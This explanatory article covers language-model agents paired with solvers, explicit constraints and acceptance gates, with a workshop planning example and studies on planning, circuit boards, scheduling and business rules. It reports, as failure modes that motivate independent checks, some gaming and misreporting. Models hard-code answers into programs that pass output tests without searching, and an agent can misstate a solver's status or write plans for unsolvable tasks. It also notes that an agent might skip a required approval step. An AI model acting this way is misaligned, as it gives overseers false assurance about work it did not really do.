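# Language-model agents with solvers and explicit constraints: generating designs and testing them against business rules

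## What are solvers, constraints and acceptance gates?

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Since about 2023, researchers and software firms have been connecting such models to solvers, an older kind of program that uses a fixed algorithm to compute an answer to a formally stated problem. A person describes a production plan, a staff roster or a machine part in ordinary words. The language model turns the description into a formal statement, the solver computes an answer, and another program checks that answer against a list of written conditions before anyone acts on it. Engineers use this arrangement for design, where most of the conditions come from physics, and businesses use it for planning and scheduling, where many come from contracts, budgets and company policy.

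### Language models and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts language models with ordinary software, which programmers write as explicit instructions. A language model learns from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of connections in a large network whenever the network's output is wrong. This procedure does not store a condition such as "no more than 400 machine hours" as a rule that the program must check.

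An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a software tool, such as a web browser, a database or a solver, then reads the result and continues, with less human supervision than a chat requires.

A language model's text reads equally well whether or not the plan it describes is possible. Vyas and Stoev (2026) base their whole method on this point in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, fifty achievable design goals in five fields, including drone rotors, electrical filters and drug formulations. Working alone, the model produced physically valid designs for 26 goals (52 percent). When it could submit its designs to a physics program and revise them after each rejection, the number rose to 44 (88 percent).

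Fifty goals are a sample, and another fifty would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that covers the true value in about 95% of samples. The interval is 39 to 65 percent for the model alone and 76 to 94 percent for the model with the physics program. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many trials. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for how closely the goals, which Vyas and Stoev wrote themselves, resemble those a working engineer would bring.

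Results on business-style problems are similar. A constraint is a condition written so that a program can test it, and a solution is feasible if it meets every constraint. On seven standard optimization problems, *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) found that general-purpose language models gave feasible answers in 2 to 100 percent of cases, with vehicle routing among the hardest problems. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) identified feasibility as the main bottleneck for six leading models working without a solver. Both tests date from February 2026, and newer models may well do better. Even with a high success rate, a particular plan may be infeasible. Checking its numbers against the constraints shows whether it is, usually in a fraction of a second.

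### The workshop problem

ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026) announces that assistants such as Claude and Codex can now call the solvers in ojAlgo, an open-source mathematics library. The post includes a small production problem that illustrates the parts. A workshop earns 45 on each chair and 80 on each table. A chair takes 2 machine hours and a table takes 5, and 400 machine hours are available. The workshop can sell at most 100 chairs and 40 tables, and it must decide how many of each to make to earn the most.

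In the post, the assistant writes the problem in a standard text format and sends it to the solver, which returns 100 chairs and 40 tables for a profit of 7,700. The plan uses exactly 400 hours.

Now add a business rule, that is, a condition an organization sets on its own decisions: at least a third of the pieces must be tables. The post has no such rule, and its plan would break it, since 40 tables out of 140 pieces is under 29 percent. The workshop therefore needs a new specification, the formal statement that a solver receives. It consists of variables, data, constraints and an objective, the quantity to make as large or as small as the constraints allow. With *c* for the number of chairs and *t* for the number of tables, it looks like this:

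| Part | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Whole numbers of chairs and tables | c, t = 0, 1, 2, … |
| Objective | The largest possible profit | maximize 45c + 80t |
| Constraint | Machine hours | 2c + 5t ≤ 400 |
| Constraints | Sales limits | c ≤ 100 and t ≤ 40 |
| Constraint | Business rule on tables | t ≥ (c + t)/3 |

The data are the fixed numbers in the right-hand column.

The problem is small enough to solve by hand. Multiplying the business rule by 3 gives 3t ≥ c + t, which simplifies to c ≤ 2t, or at most two chairs per table. The profit, 45c + 80t, is therefore at most 45 × 2t + 80t = 170t. Since t is at most 40, no permitted plan earns more than 170 × 40 = 6,800. Only a plan of 80 chairs and 40 tables earns that much, because 170t is below 6,800 when there are fewer than 40 tables, and with 40 tables, each chair short of 80 reduces the profit by 45. This plan takes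 160 + 200 = 360 machine hours.

The rule reduces the workshop's profit by 900. It also leaves 40 machine hours unused, so machine time no longer limits profit, and buying more of it would add none.

### Kinds of solver

The workshop problem is nearly linear optimization, in which the objective and every constraint are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. In linear optimization, the permitted plans fill a region with flat sides. If a best plan exists and the region has corners, at least one corner is a best plan, so an algorithm can move from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner improves the objective. But the workshop can make only whole chairs and tables, so its problem is integer optimization, which is harder because rounding a fractional answer can break a constraint or miss the best plan. A common method first ignores the whole-number requirement, which gives a bound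 on the best possible profit. It then splits the problem into two parts (for example, at most 12 tables and at least 13), bounds the profit in each, and drops any part whose bound is below the profit of a plan already found.

Constraint programming mainly concerns finding any solution at all. Google's *Constraint Optimization* describes it as identifying feasible solutions from a very large set of candidates, under constraints of almost any form and sometimes with no objective. In its example, a company has four employees and three shifts a day, so three people work each day and one has the day off. That allows 24 arrangements a day and more than 4.5 billion a week. Further rules, such as a minimum number of working days for each person, reduce the number, and the solver keeps track of which schedules remain possible.

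Logic solvers decide whether a set of statements can all be true together. A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes statements about true-or-false variables. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles statements about numbers and other kinds of data. If an SMT solver were given all the workshop's constraints plus the statement that profit exceeds 6,800, a result of "unsatisfiable" would prove that no better plan exists. The families of solvers overlap in practice. For example, Google's CP-SAT solver combines SAT techniques with constraint programming.

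Numerical simulation predicts how a physical system will behave, using equations that usually have no exact solution. As the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains, the program solves an approximation, for example by replacing a rate of change with the difference between values at two nearby points. The result therefore contains an error that somebody has to estimate. A simulation evaluates one design at a time, so finding a good design also takes an optimizer that runs the simulation on successive designs. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes AgenticTO, a system that connects an agent to a simulation and an optimizer. It works out where to put a limited amount of material inside a mechanical part so that the part is as stiff as possible under its load. To calculate how the part deforms,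 it divides the space into small blocks, as many as 73.7 million in the largest trials.

### What a solver's status means

An optimization or constraint solver returns a status along with any solution, and an agent that ignores the status can badly misreport the result. The chapter *Parameters* in Dominik Krupke's online primer on CP-SAT lists five statuses.

"Optimal" means that the solver has found a feasible solution and that no feasible solution scores better. "Feasible" means that it has found a solution that meets every constraint but hasn't proved that it is the best. Suppose the search stops at 78 chairs and 39 tables, with a profit of 6,630 and a proven upper bound of 6,800. This plan's profit is at most 2.5 percent below the best possible, and many firms would accept it to save computing time. "Infeasible" means that no solution can meet all the constraints. If the workshop signed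 a contract for at least 90 chairs, the solver would report "infeasible", because the business rule would require 45 tables and the workshop can sell only 40.

"Unknown" means the solver stopped, often at a time limit, without finding a solution or proving that none exists. An agent that reports this to the user as "impossible" is making a claim the solver has not proved.

The fifth status, "model invalid", means that the specification is malformed. For badly written input, ojAlgo's service also returns the offending line with advice on what to write instead, so that the assistant can try again. Such messages help with only some failures. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) attributes 21 to 31 percent of failures to pure coding errors. When the formulation is wrong, the code can run without errors and solve the wrong problem.

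Commercial solvers make finer distinctions. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* includes "unbounded", which means the objective could improve without limit. If profit can grow forever, somebody has usually left out a constraint. Gurobi also qualifies "optimal" with "subject to tolerances", because the solver calculates with rounded numbers and accepts very small violations, typically around a millionth. This hardly matters for chairs, but it can matter when a specification mixes very large and very small quantities.

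A plan is optimal only relative to the specification supplied. The plans worth 7,700 and 6,800 are each optimal for their own list of constraints, and the solver cannot determine which list the workshop meant. Krupke similarly warns that bounds can create a false sense of quality, because the model and the data are usually imperfect. For instance, the 5 hours for a table may be an average that varies from week to week, but the solver treats it as exact.

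### Verification and validation

Engineers have long described this gap by distinguishing verification from validation. The National Research Council defines verification as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of a mathematical model, and validation as determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. More loosely, verification means checking whether the stated problem was solved correctly, and validation means checking whether it was the right problem.

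For the workshop, verification consists of arithmetic and a proof. Anyone can confirm that 80 chairs and 40 tables take 360 hours, and the ceiling of 170t shows that no plan is better. Validation means asking the owner whether "a third of the pieces" meant pieces made or pieces sold, and whether it covered this month's production or the whole year's. The solver would run just as smoothly on a specification that reversed the rule and required a third of the pieces to be chairs.

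Yang and Wang apply the distinction to language agents and refine it. They consider comparing a specification with what the engineer wrote to be still a form of verification, because the written brief serves as the standard, while asking the engineer about facts the brief left out is closer to validation. The refinement is useful because a program can help a good deal with the comparison if someone has first written down the correct reading, but the missing facts have to come from a person or from records outside the conversation. This matters in optimization because, as Peran and colleagues point out, an agent that calls a solver inherits the solver's mathematical guarantees only when the formulation is correct.

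### From request to release

An acceptance gate is a check outside the language model that a result must pass before anyone releases it or acts on it. The gate's record of its checks and the values it computed is called a certificate. AgenticTO tests the agent's proposed specification against 13 fixed rules before solving starts, because a mistake caught then wastes only milliseconds of computing, while one caught after a very large solve wastes minutes. The solver then returns a certificate for its numerical result, and the system releases the design only if the certificate is satisfactory.

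Suppose the workshop goes through the same sequence again. The owner's request includes the business rule, but the agent leaves the rule out of the specification. The solver returns 100 chairs and 40 tables with the status "optimal", which is correct for the specification it received.

The gate is a short program that holds the workshop's own list of conditions and checks the two numbers against each. Machine hours come to 400 against a limit of 400, and both sales figures are within bounds. The business rule requires three times the number of tables to be at least the number of pieces, but 120 is 20 short of 140. The gate rejects the plan and returns the failed condition with those figures. The agent adds the missing constraint and calls the solver again, which now returns 80 chairs and 40 tables. The gate computes 360 machine hours, and for the business rule, three times the number of tables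 and the number of pieces are both 120. It passes the plan, and the certificate lists the values.

The gate caught the omission only because someone had entered the rule in its list independently of the agent. If the rule had been missing from that list too, the gate would have passed a plan it should have refused, which is called a false acceptance. Checking a plan's numbers against the constraints also does not show that the plan is the best one. A plan of 10 chairs and 10 tables would meet every condition on the list, so showing that 6,800 is the maximum requires the solver's proof or a bound that the gate can recompute.

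A gate may also be unable to reach a decision. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines three verdicts: the condition holds, the condition does not hold, and the gate could not determine which. The third applies only to cases such as a malformed call or a missing reference file. If the agent submits an empty plan, the gate rejects it, because having nothing to check counts as a result. Vyas and Stoev also use three outcomes, "certified", "impossible" and "unknown", but they reserve "unknown" for goals outside what their physics program covers.

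After a rejection, the system has to decide what to repair. *OptiLoop* (2026) describes a procedure for optimization programs written by a language model. The system collects evidence from short trial runs and an inspection of the code, and a diagnosis module then chooses whether to accept the program, fix the code or reformulate the problem. If the module chooses "accept" despite a hard failure in the evidence, a fixed rule overrides that choice and the system reformulates the problem. It then generates new solver code from the corrected formulation and checks again. Retries are limited, so a run can end without an accepted result.

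## Which decisions should the model make, and which should the solver make?

In the workshop example, the agent wrote a specification and the solver chose the numbers, but the work can be divided differently. The agent could guess the numbers and let a checker correct it. The agent could instead state one relation, such as "at least a third of the pieces must be tables", and leave the rest to a tool that already holds the prices and machine hours. Or an ordinary program could run the whole process and call the model only to read the owner's message.

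The evidence so far favours having the model make the decisions that require interpreting a request, and having other software calculate what follows from them. The benefit varies greatly with the task and the model, and some tasks have no suitable solver.

| Division of work | The model supplies | Other software supplies | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and check | A complete solution | Checks and error messages | The model suggests 100 chairs and 40 tables, and a checker reports that the business rule fails |
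| Specify and solve | Variables, data, constraints and objective | The solution | The model writes the formulas, and the solver returns 80 chairs and 40 tables |
| Relate and derive | Relations among named things | All the numbers | The model states the rule on tables, and a tool that already holds the other data works out the plan |
| Program in control | Answers to single tasks | The order of steps and every branch | A program has the model read the owner's message, then calls the solver and the gate itself |

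### Proposing and checking

The best-known version of propose-and-check is LLM-Modulo, a framework that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues described in *Position* (2024). Their subject was planning in the computer-science sense, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A standard test is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 was the best model the group had tested at the time, but across several kinds of planning problem, an average of only about 12 percent of its plans could be carried out and reached the goal.

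GPT-4 was also a poor judge of its own work. When it criticized its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, the results got worse, because it failed to recognize correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. LLM-Modulo therefore puts the checking outside the model:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. A converter, often the model itself, puts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
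3. Several checkers test the plan. "Hard" checkers cover matters such as timing and resources. "Soft" ones cover style and preferences, and may themselves use a language model.
4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the system releases it. Otherwise a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt. A complaint can be a bare "try again", a list of every error or a suggested correction.
5. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the budget runs out.

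A procedure is sound if every answer it releases is correct, and complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. In LLM-Modulo, soundness depends on the checkers. A weak model makes the system succeed less often, but a hard checker that tests correctly still rejects any plan that violates its constraint. Completeness depends on the model, because the checkers can't release a plan that the model never suggests.

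Neither property ensures that the released plan is good, as the workshop's plan of 10 chairs and 10 tables showed. The loop also cannot prove that a problem is infeasible, so if the model fails ten times, the loop should report the status as "unknown" rather than "infeasible".

Kambhampati and colleagues considered having the model write a specification for a solver, but rejected this as the general design. A solver restricts what a problem may contain, and its search may take too long. Checkers are easier to combine. For example, one can test the budget, another the timetable, and a person can act as a third. The researchers conceded that a solver may use orders of magnitude fewer resources on problems it can handle.

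GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems. With error messages from VAL, a program that tests a plan against a formal description of the permitted actions, its success rate in Blocksworld reached 82 percent within 15 rounds. In a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, the rate reached only about 10 percent, because the model seldom proposed anything plausible.

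*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four scheduling tasks with up to ten rounds each. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3 to 23.9 percent on travel plans with budgets and other conditions, from 3.4 to 40 percent on trips through several cities, and from 56.1 to 83.3 percent on finding meeting times. Every released plan had passed the checkers, but more than three quarters of the budgeted travel requests had no accepted plan.

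These checkers were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so a plan that passed was correct by the benchmark's definition, and the model received feedback from the same code that graded it. A business has no such program and must write its own checks, which may miss conditions that matter.

### What later reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of one, OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8 percent of the standard Blocksworld problems but only about 24 percent of 110 longer ones. Adding an outside checker and up to seven rounds of feedback raised the success rate on the longer problems to 98.2 percent. A similar loop raised the success rate on travel planning from 10 to 65 percent.

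The model was much worse at recognizing impossible tasks. Given 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution, o1-preview identified 27 as unsolvable. For 54, it wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong.

Newer models have overturned the claim in the title of *Position* that language models can't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini still solved 231.

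An eleven-problem lead is small, and the totals don't show how much the results varied by type of problem. Gemini solved 44 of 45 Childsnack problems, while the conventional planners solved 18 to 31. On Rovers problems, Gemini solved 16 and the planners solved 28 to 34.

These results weaken the case for keeping the model out of planning altogether, but not the case for an outside checker. Gemini failed on 115 problems, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to discard its invalid plans. A better model lets the loop solve more problems, but the loop still depends on the checker to ensure that the plans it accepts are valid.

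The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy. The test accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. This matters for business problems, which usually require the cheapest or most profitable plan.

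Researchers have also begun using verification to steer reasoning models while they are still working, as in *interwhen* (2026), which builds on LLM-Modulo.

### Writing a specification for a solver

When the model writes a specification, the solver searches for a solution that satisfies it. If the specification is wrong, the solver's proofs may not hold for the real problem. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes an early system of this kind. GPT-4 turned travel requests into code for Z3, an SMT solver, which could search for up to 30 minutes per trip. When GPT-4 and o1-preview planned the trips directly, they struggled to satisfy all the constraints together.

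Translating a problem into a specification adds a step that can go wrong. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) compared models that solved problems directly with models that wrote programs to solve them. Writing a program gave worse results in 12 of 16 pairings of a reasoning model with a set of problems. Ordinary Python beat code for an SMT solver in 15 of 24 pairings. The solver suits such problems better, but models have seen far more Python in training.

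A business rule is often a one-sentence addition to a familiar problem, and language models are particularly weak at handling such additions. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added a single sentence to standard planning problems, for example that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block must move immediately after. Success rates roughly halved, both for models that planned directly and for models that wrote specifications. Without the added sentence, models that wrote specifications had handled larger problems and changed wording better than models that planned directly, but the added constraint removed much of that advantage.

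The model may also do work assigned to the solver. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld. In 85 percent of the attempts, the model tried out values for the unknowns in its reasoning text before writing the program. These trials took up 24 percent of all the reasoning text. The program usually then computed the answer itself, so the effort was merely wasted.

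However, in 9 percent of the programs that ran, some or all of the answer came from the model's reasoning. In the extreme case, the program only prints an answer the model has already worked out. In the workshop, such a program would print "80 chairs, 40 tables" without searching. It would pass a test on this month's data, but it would print the same numbers next month even if fewer machine hours were available. There would also be no support for a claim that its plan was optimal.

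Amonkar and colleagues found that all 26 programs that printed a correct answer the model had already reached in its reasoning passed the usual test of the output. When the model's reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed that answer was correct, while programs that ran their own search found the right answer in 32 percent of 84 such cases.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the data worked far better. The model was given names such as "Person1" and "T1" in place of real people and times, and the program received the actual values only when it ran. The text devoted to solving fell by 97 percent, with no loss of accuracy. The test covered two models and two kinds of scheduling problem in which the data are easy to separate from the structure. In the workshop example, the model can likewise write "hours per table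 times number of tables" without being given the 5 hours that a table takes.

### Stating relations and deriving the numbers

A system can also restrict what the model outputs instead of hiding data from it. *RAC* (Relational Agent Contract; Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model every number but accepts only relations from it. Its main test was the design of printed circuit boards, which hold electronic components and the copper tracks that connect them.

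They give "capacitor C1 should be close to chip U1" as a typical design decision. They argue that a tool cannot derive this decision because somebody has to interpret the requirement. Once the decision is made, a solver can calculate suitable positions, and a separate program can measure the finished board to check whether C1 is close to U1.

A task is τ = (c, r, 𝒴, Φ). The context c holds the fixed facts, such as the board's outline, its components, the required connections and the design rules. The requirement r is what the board should achieve. 𝒴 is the set of possible boards, and Φ = {φ₁, …, φₘ} is the set of constraints. Each constraint φᵢ(c, r, y) equals 1 if board y meets it and 0 if not. A board is valid only if every constraint equals 1.

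The contract itself has five parts, 𝒞 = (𝒪, 𝒜, E, V, F):

- 𝒪, observations: the model receives the current state in a fixed format, including exact coordinates.
- 𝒜, actions: the model adds, changes or removes relations among named objects. It cannot enter a coordinate or a distance in millimetres. Where size matters, it picks a class such as "tight", "close" or "loose".
- E, realization: a tool works out all the relations together and produces the next board, y′ = E(c, y, a), where a is the model's action. The tool either involves no randomness or uses a recorded random seed, so anyone can repeat the step.
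- V, verification: a separate checker tests every constraint on the new board. It does not rely on the tool's own report of which relations it satisfied.
- F, feedback: the model learns which checks failed, by how much, which relations conflict and which it could relax. It then revises its relations.

In one recorded task, connector J1 had to sit at the left edge of the board and J2 at the right edge. GPT-5.6-Luna submitted two relations, "board_edge(J1, left)" and "board_edge(J2, right)". The tool placed the connectors and routed the copper. The checker measured each connector at 1.00 millimetre from its edge, which was the task's limit, and found no design-rule violations.

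### The circuit-board experiment

Zheng and colleagues tested nine models on 98 tasks: 42 on routing copper tracks, 31 on placing components, 17 on both and 8 on repairing existing boards. The models included GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several open models. Each attempt allowed at most five calls to the model. A board counted as a "clean pass" only if it met every constraint.

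The models worked through six interfaces, which differed in what the model had to submit:

| Interface | What the model submits | Average clean-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Every position and copper path | 23.2% |
| Coordinates with Python | The same, with Python available for calculations | 21.0% |
| Candidate selection | A choice among layouts that the tools propose | 37.4% |
| Sequential relations | One relation at a time | 62.4% |
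| Requirements only | General requirements, leaving the design decisions to the tools | 74.0% |
| RAC | All relations together | 90.9% |

RAC had the highest rate for all nine models. Eight of them reached between 89.8 and 95.9 percent with it, while the highest rate with any other interface was 80.6 percent. The ninth, Kimi-K2.7, reached 77.6 percent with RAC and 61.2 percent with its next-best interface. RAC also used the least text on average for eight of the nine models, though it tied with requirements-only delegation for one of those eight.

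In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the interface affected results far more than the choice of model. Both GPT-5.6-Luna and the higher-tier GPT-5.6-Sol stayed below 33 percent with coordinates and above 91 percent with RAC throughout. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that a nominally stronger model does not guarantee a better board, since Luna beat Sol by 95.9 to 92.9 percent. That gap is three tasks out of 98, and it reversed when they repeated the test with four different programs running the agent, with Sol passing 92 to 94 tasks and Luna 90 or 91.

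### Why Python did not help

Access to Python improved the result for only one of the nine models, by two tasks, and the other eight did slightly worse. This suggests that poor arithmetic was not why the models failed at coordinates.

The likely reason is that arithmetic is a small part of the problem. Python can calculate that two tracks are 0.1 millimetres too close, but the model must still decide where to move them. The constraints are also coupled, so moving one component can break a clearance, block another track and separate a capacitor from its chip. To use Python well, the model would have to write a layout optimizer in a few calls.

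Errors also accumulate when the model sets each coordinate itself. If a board needs 40 coordinates and the model gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 40 right only about 45 percent of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). With RAC, the same model might submit two to eight relations, and a dedicated tool searches for positions that satisfy them all at once.

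The other interfaces show that the tools cannot do everything either. When the tools received only the requirements, they also made the design decisions, and the pass rate fell from 90.9 to 74.0 percent. A tool can produce a board that obeys every design rule and still put a capacitor in the wrong place because its input doesn't specify which chip the capacitor serves.

Submitting relations one at a time gave 62.4 percent. A tool that places one component without information about the next can block a position needed later. The five-call limit may also explain part of the gap, because one of the published example tasks needed eight relations.

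Relations also help when a design changes. Starting from 153 layouts that had passed, Zheng and colleagues shrank or enlarged the board by 20 percent or shrank the components by 25 percent. They kept the original relations and reran the placement tool without calling the model. This produced a valid board in 411 of 459 cases (89.5 percent). Taking the best result in each case from three methods that ignored the relations produced a valid board in 301 cases (65.6 percent).

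### The job-shop experiment

Job-shop scheduling is closer to everyday operations work. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The usual aim is a short makespan, the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last. Zheng and colleagues tested the same nine models on 30 standard problems with 10 to 20 jobs and 5 or 10 machines, giving each model three attempts per problem.

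With RAC, the model submitted a priority order for the jobs and up to eight firm relations of the form "this operation must end before that one starts". A scheduling program then worked out the times. In the comparison condition, the model instead wrote Python code, which could print either the same relations for the same scheduling program or start times directly.

RAC passed in 260 of 270 cases (96.3%) and Python in 161 (59.6%). The 95% interval for the difference is 31 to 42 percentage points. In the Python condition, the model had full access to a capable scheduler but had to write a working program to use it.

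The average hides differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 16.7 percent with Python to 100 percent with RAC. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached 100 percent with both, although Opus 5 needed later attempts to do so with Python. Models that write code reliably may therefore gain little from relations in scheduling. In the board experiment, however, the same two models passed under 30 percent of tasks with coordinates and about 90 percent or more with RAC.

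The threshold for a pass was also lenient. A schedule had to be valid and have a makespan of at most 1.25 times the known optimum. For one problem the optimum is 890 time units, so a schedule of 1,112 would pass, though a factory might reject it for taking almost a quarter longer than necessary. The 96.3 percent therefore measures how often the models delivered a valid schedule within this limit, not how close they came to the optimum. The scheduling program also met the threshold in every check of a control run without a model.

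### What the relational design requires

RAC needs a tool to turn relations into a finished result and an independent checker to test it. Circuit boards and job shops have mature software for both. For many business decisions, somebody would have to build them, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is substantial work. RAC can't handle requirements that nobody can write as a testable condition, such as a vague preference.

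They also wrote the checkers that determined what counted as a pass. The checkers worked separately from the placement tool, which guards against errors in the tool's report but not against a condition that everyone forgot.

The permitted relations also fit the tasks closely. The tasks involve edge placement, symmetry, alignment and areas to keep clear, and the interface offers relations for each. But an engineer who needed a spacing of exactly 3.2 millimetres could not specify it. Success rates may well be lower on boards with unforeseen requirements.

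A smaller test suggests that the idea extends beyond layouts and schedules. Eight models described the operation they wanted in programs for microcontrollers, the small computers inside devices, and a tool wrote the code. Across 998 comparable cases, this approach had a pass rate of 72.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the best interface in which the model wrote the code itself.

### Letting a program control the process

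Many business tasks are a sequence of steps with a calculation in the middle. Before placing an order, a purchasing department may need to read the request, check the budget and get approval if the order exceeds a certain amount. An agent that chooses its own sequence might skip the approval.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) assigns loops, branches and the order of steps to ordinary code, and leaves language and judgement to the model. In its example, a model working through a list of web pages to fetch may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a loop in code runs exactly as many times as the programmer specified.

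Some firms already have a process description that can serve this purpose. BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation) is a standard way to diagram a process, with "gateways" where the path divides. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes software that turns such a diagram into a running program. At each gateway, the program tests stored values, such as the amount of an order, to choose the next step. Some steps run fixed calculations, others ask a person, and only those marked as "agentic" go to a language model.

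A rule engine, a program that draws conclusions from written rules, can direct a conversation in the same way. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe a design in which the rules determine the next question and the model phrases it. After the person replies, a separate call to a model judges only whether the reply answers the question. The rule engine then moves on, repeats the question or, after a set number of attempts, passes the case to an employee. In their tests, this design usually did better than a model working from rules in its prompt, though in one case it was less accurate until they corrected the judging step.

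The drawback of fixed control is that a program can follow only the paths somebody foresaw. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a paper on translating old business software, describes control by the model as well suited to open-ended or exploratory work. But small variations in the model's output can send the process down different paths, which makes its cost and results hard to predict. Work gains less from letting the model choose the path when the stages are known and a program can check the intermediate results.

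The rules may also cover only some cases. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a university with three applications. Its rules admit one applicant and refuse another, but do not decide the third case, in which the file lists a degree from Bologna and an English test score of 7.0. Only this file goes to the model, which writes an assessment for an admissions officer, who makes the decision. The file goes to the model because the rules do not decide the case, regardless of the model's confidence. Handschuh and colleagues have only run a demonstration so far, and have not yet measured how many cases the system would pass on to people or how accurate the rules' decisions would be.

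## How do business rules become constraints that a machine can check?

In the university example, the rules settled two of the three applications because somebody had already rewritten them as conditions on fields in a file. Most business rules start as prose in a handbook, a contract or a regulation. Turning one into a condition a program can test usually takes five steps: working out what the terms mean and where the data come from, deciding on the exceptions, writing the rule in a formal notation, testing it on cases with known answers, and having a named person adopt it.

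A language model can draft the formal version of a business rule in seconds. The other steps still take people's time, mainly because policy documents leave out details that a program needs.

### Terms, data and exceptions

Handschuh and colleagues use the policy sentence "claims above 500 francs need a receipt" as an example. A "claim" could be one item or a whole expense report, so an employee who lists two 300-franc dinners on one report needs receipts only under the second reading. The firm also has to decide whether the amount includes tax and how to convert a bill in euros. Each term must then match something the firm records.

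Units cause similar errors. *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, Amazon Web Services' guide for users of its policy-checking service, gives the example of a rule that grants parental leave to full-time employees after more than 12 months. If the definition of the variable for length of employment doesn't specify months, a model that reads "I've worked here for 2 years" may enter 2 instead of 24, and the check will then wrongly find the employee ineligible.

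Policies often put a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and human readers assume that the exception overrides the rule. In formal logic, however, all the rules apply at once. AWS therefore advises writing each exception into the condition of the general rule. If the firm pays a flat daily travel allowance without asking for a receipt, the rule becomes "a claim above 500 francs that is not a daily allowance needs a receipt".

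### Decision tables and the DMN standard

A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the result for each. DMN (Decision Model and Notation) is the standard format, a companion to the BPMN process diagrams described earlier. As *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes* (2025) explains, a header row names the variables, the columns hold inputs and outputs, and a final column can hold notes. For the receipt rule, the table could look like this:

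| Amount in francs (input) | Kind of claim (input) | Receipt needed (output) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≤ 500 | any | no | |
| > 500 | daily allowance | no | Flat rate |
| > 500 | any other | yes | |

Each table also has a "hit policy", which determines what happens when a case matches several rows. Under "unique", no case may match more than one row. Under "any", several rows may match as long as they all give the same output.

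A program can check the table for gaps and overlaps before anyone uses it. If the first row read "< 500", no row would cover a claim of exactly 500 francs. If instead the other two rows read "≥ 500", a 500-franc dinner would match the first and last rows, which give opposite answers.

A finance manager can read and correct such a table without knowing how to program. *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (Porcelli, 2026) recommends combining DMN with agents partly because business leaders can then own the decision logic while engineers look after the software around it.

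### Logical rules and inequalities

The receipt rule can also be written as an "if-then" statement: if the amount is above 500 francs and the claim is not a daily allowance, then the claim needs a receipt. This version covers less than the table because it does not specify whether claims of 500 francs or less need a receipt, so a solver cannot use it to prove that a 300-franc dinner needs none. The solver can prove this if the rule states that a claim needs a receipt "if and only if" it meets both conditions.

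Inequalities suit quantities that the solver itself chooses, such as the workshop's rule t ≥ (c + t)/3. An "if" in an optimization problem usually takes an extra variable. Suppose the workshop refuses to set up its machines for fewer than 10 tables. Let *y* be 1 if it makes any tables and 0 if it makes none:

10y ≤ t ≤ 40y

When y is 0, t must also be 0. When y is 1, t must be between 10 and the sales limit of 40. The solver chooses y along with the numbers of chairs and tables.

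### Testing a draft and adopting it

Handschuh and colleagues had a model draft a rule from one policy sentence and used a program to check each draft. The program rejects a draft if it has a syntax error or draws a kind of conclusion the operator has not allowed. It then runs the draft on six cases hidden from the model and lists the existing decisions the draft would change. All five trials ended with a rule that passed the six cases, three on the first attempt and two after one repair.

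The model's first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 trials when the checker returned only "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the error message explained what to change.

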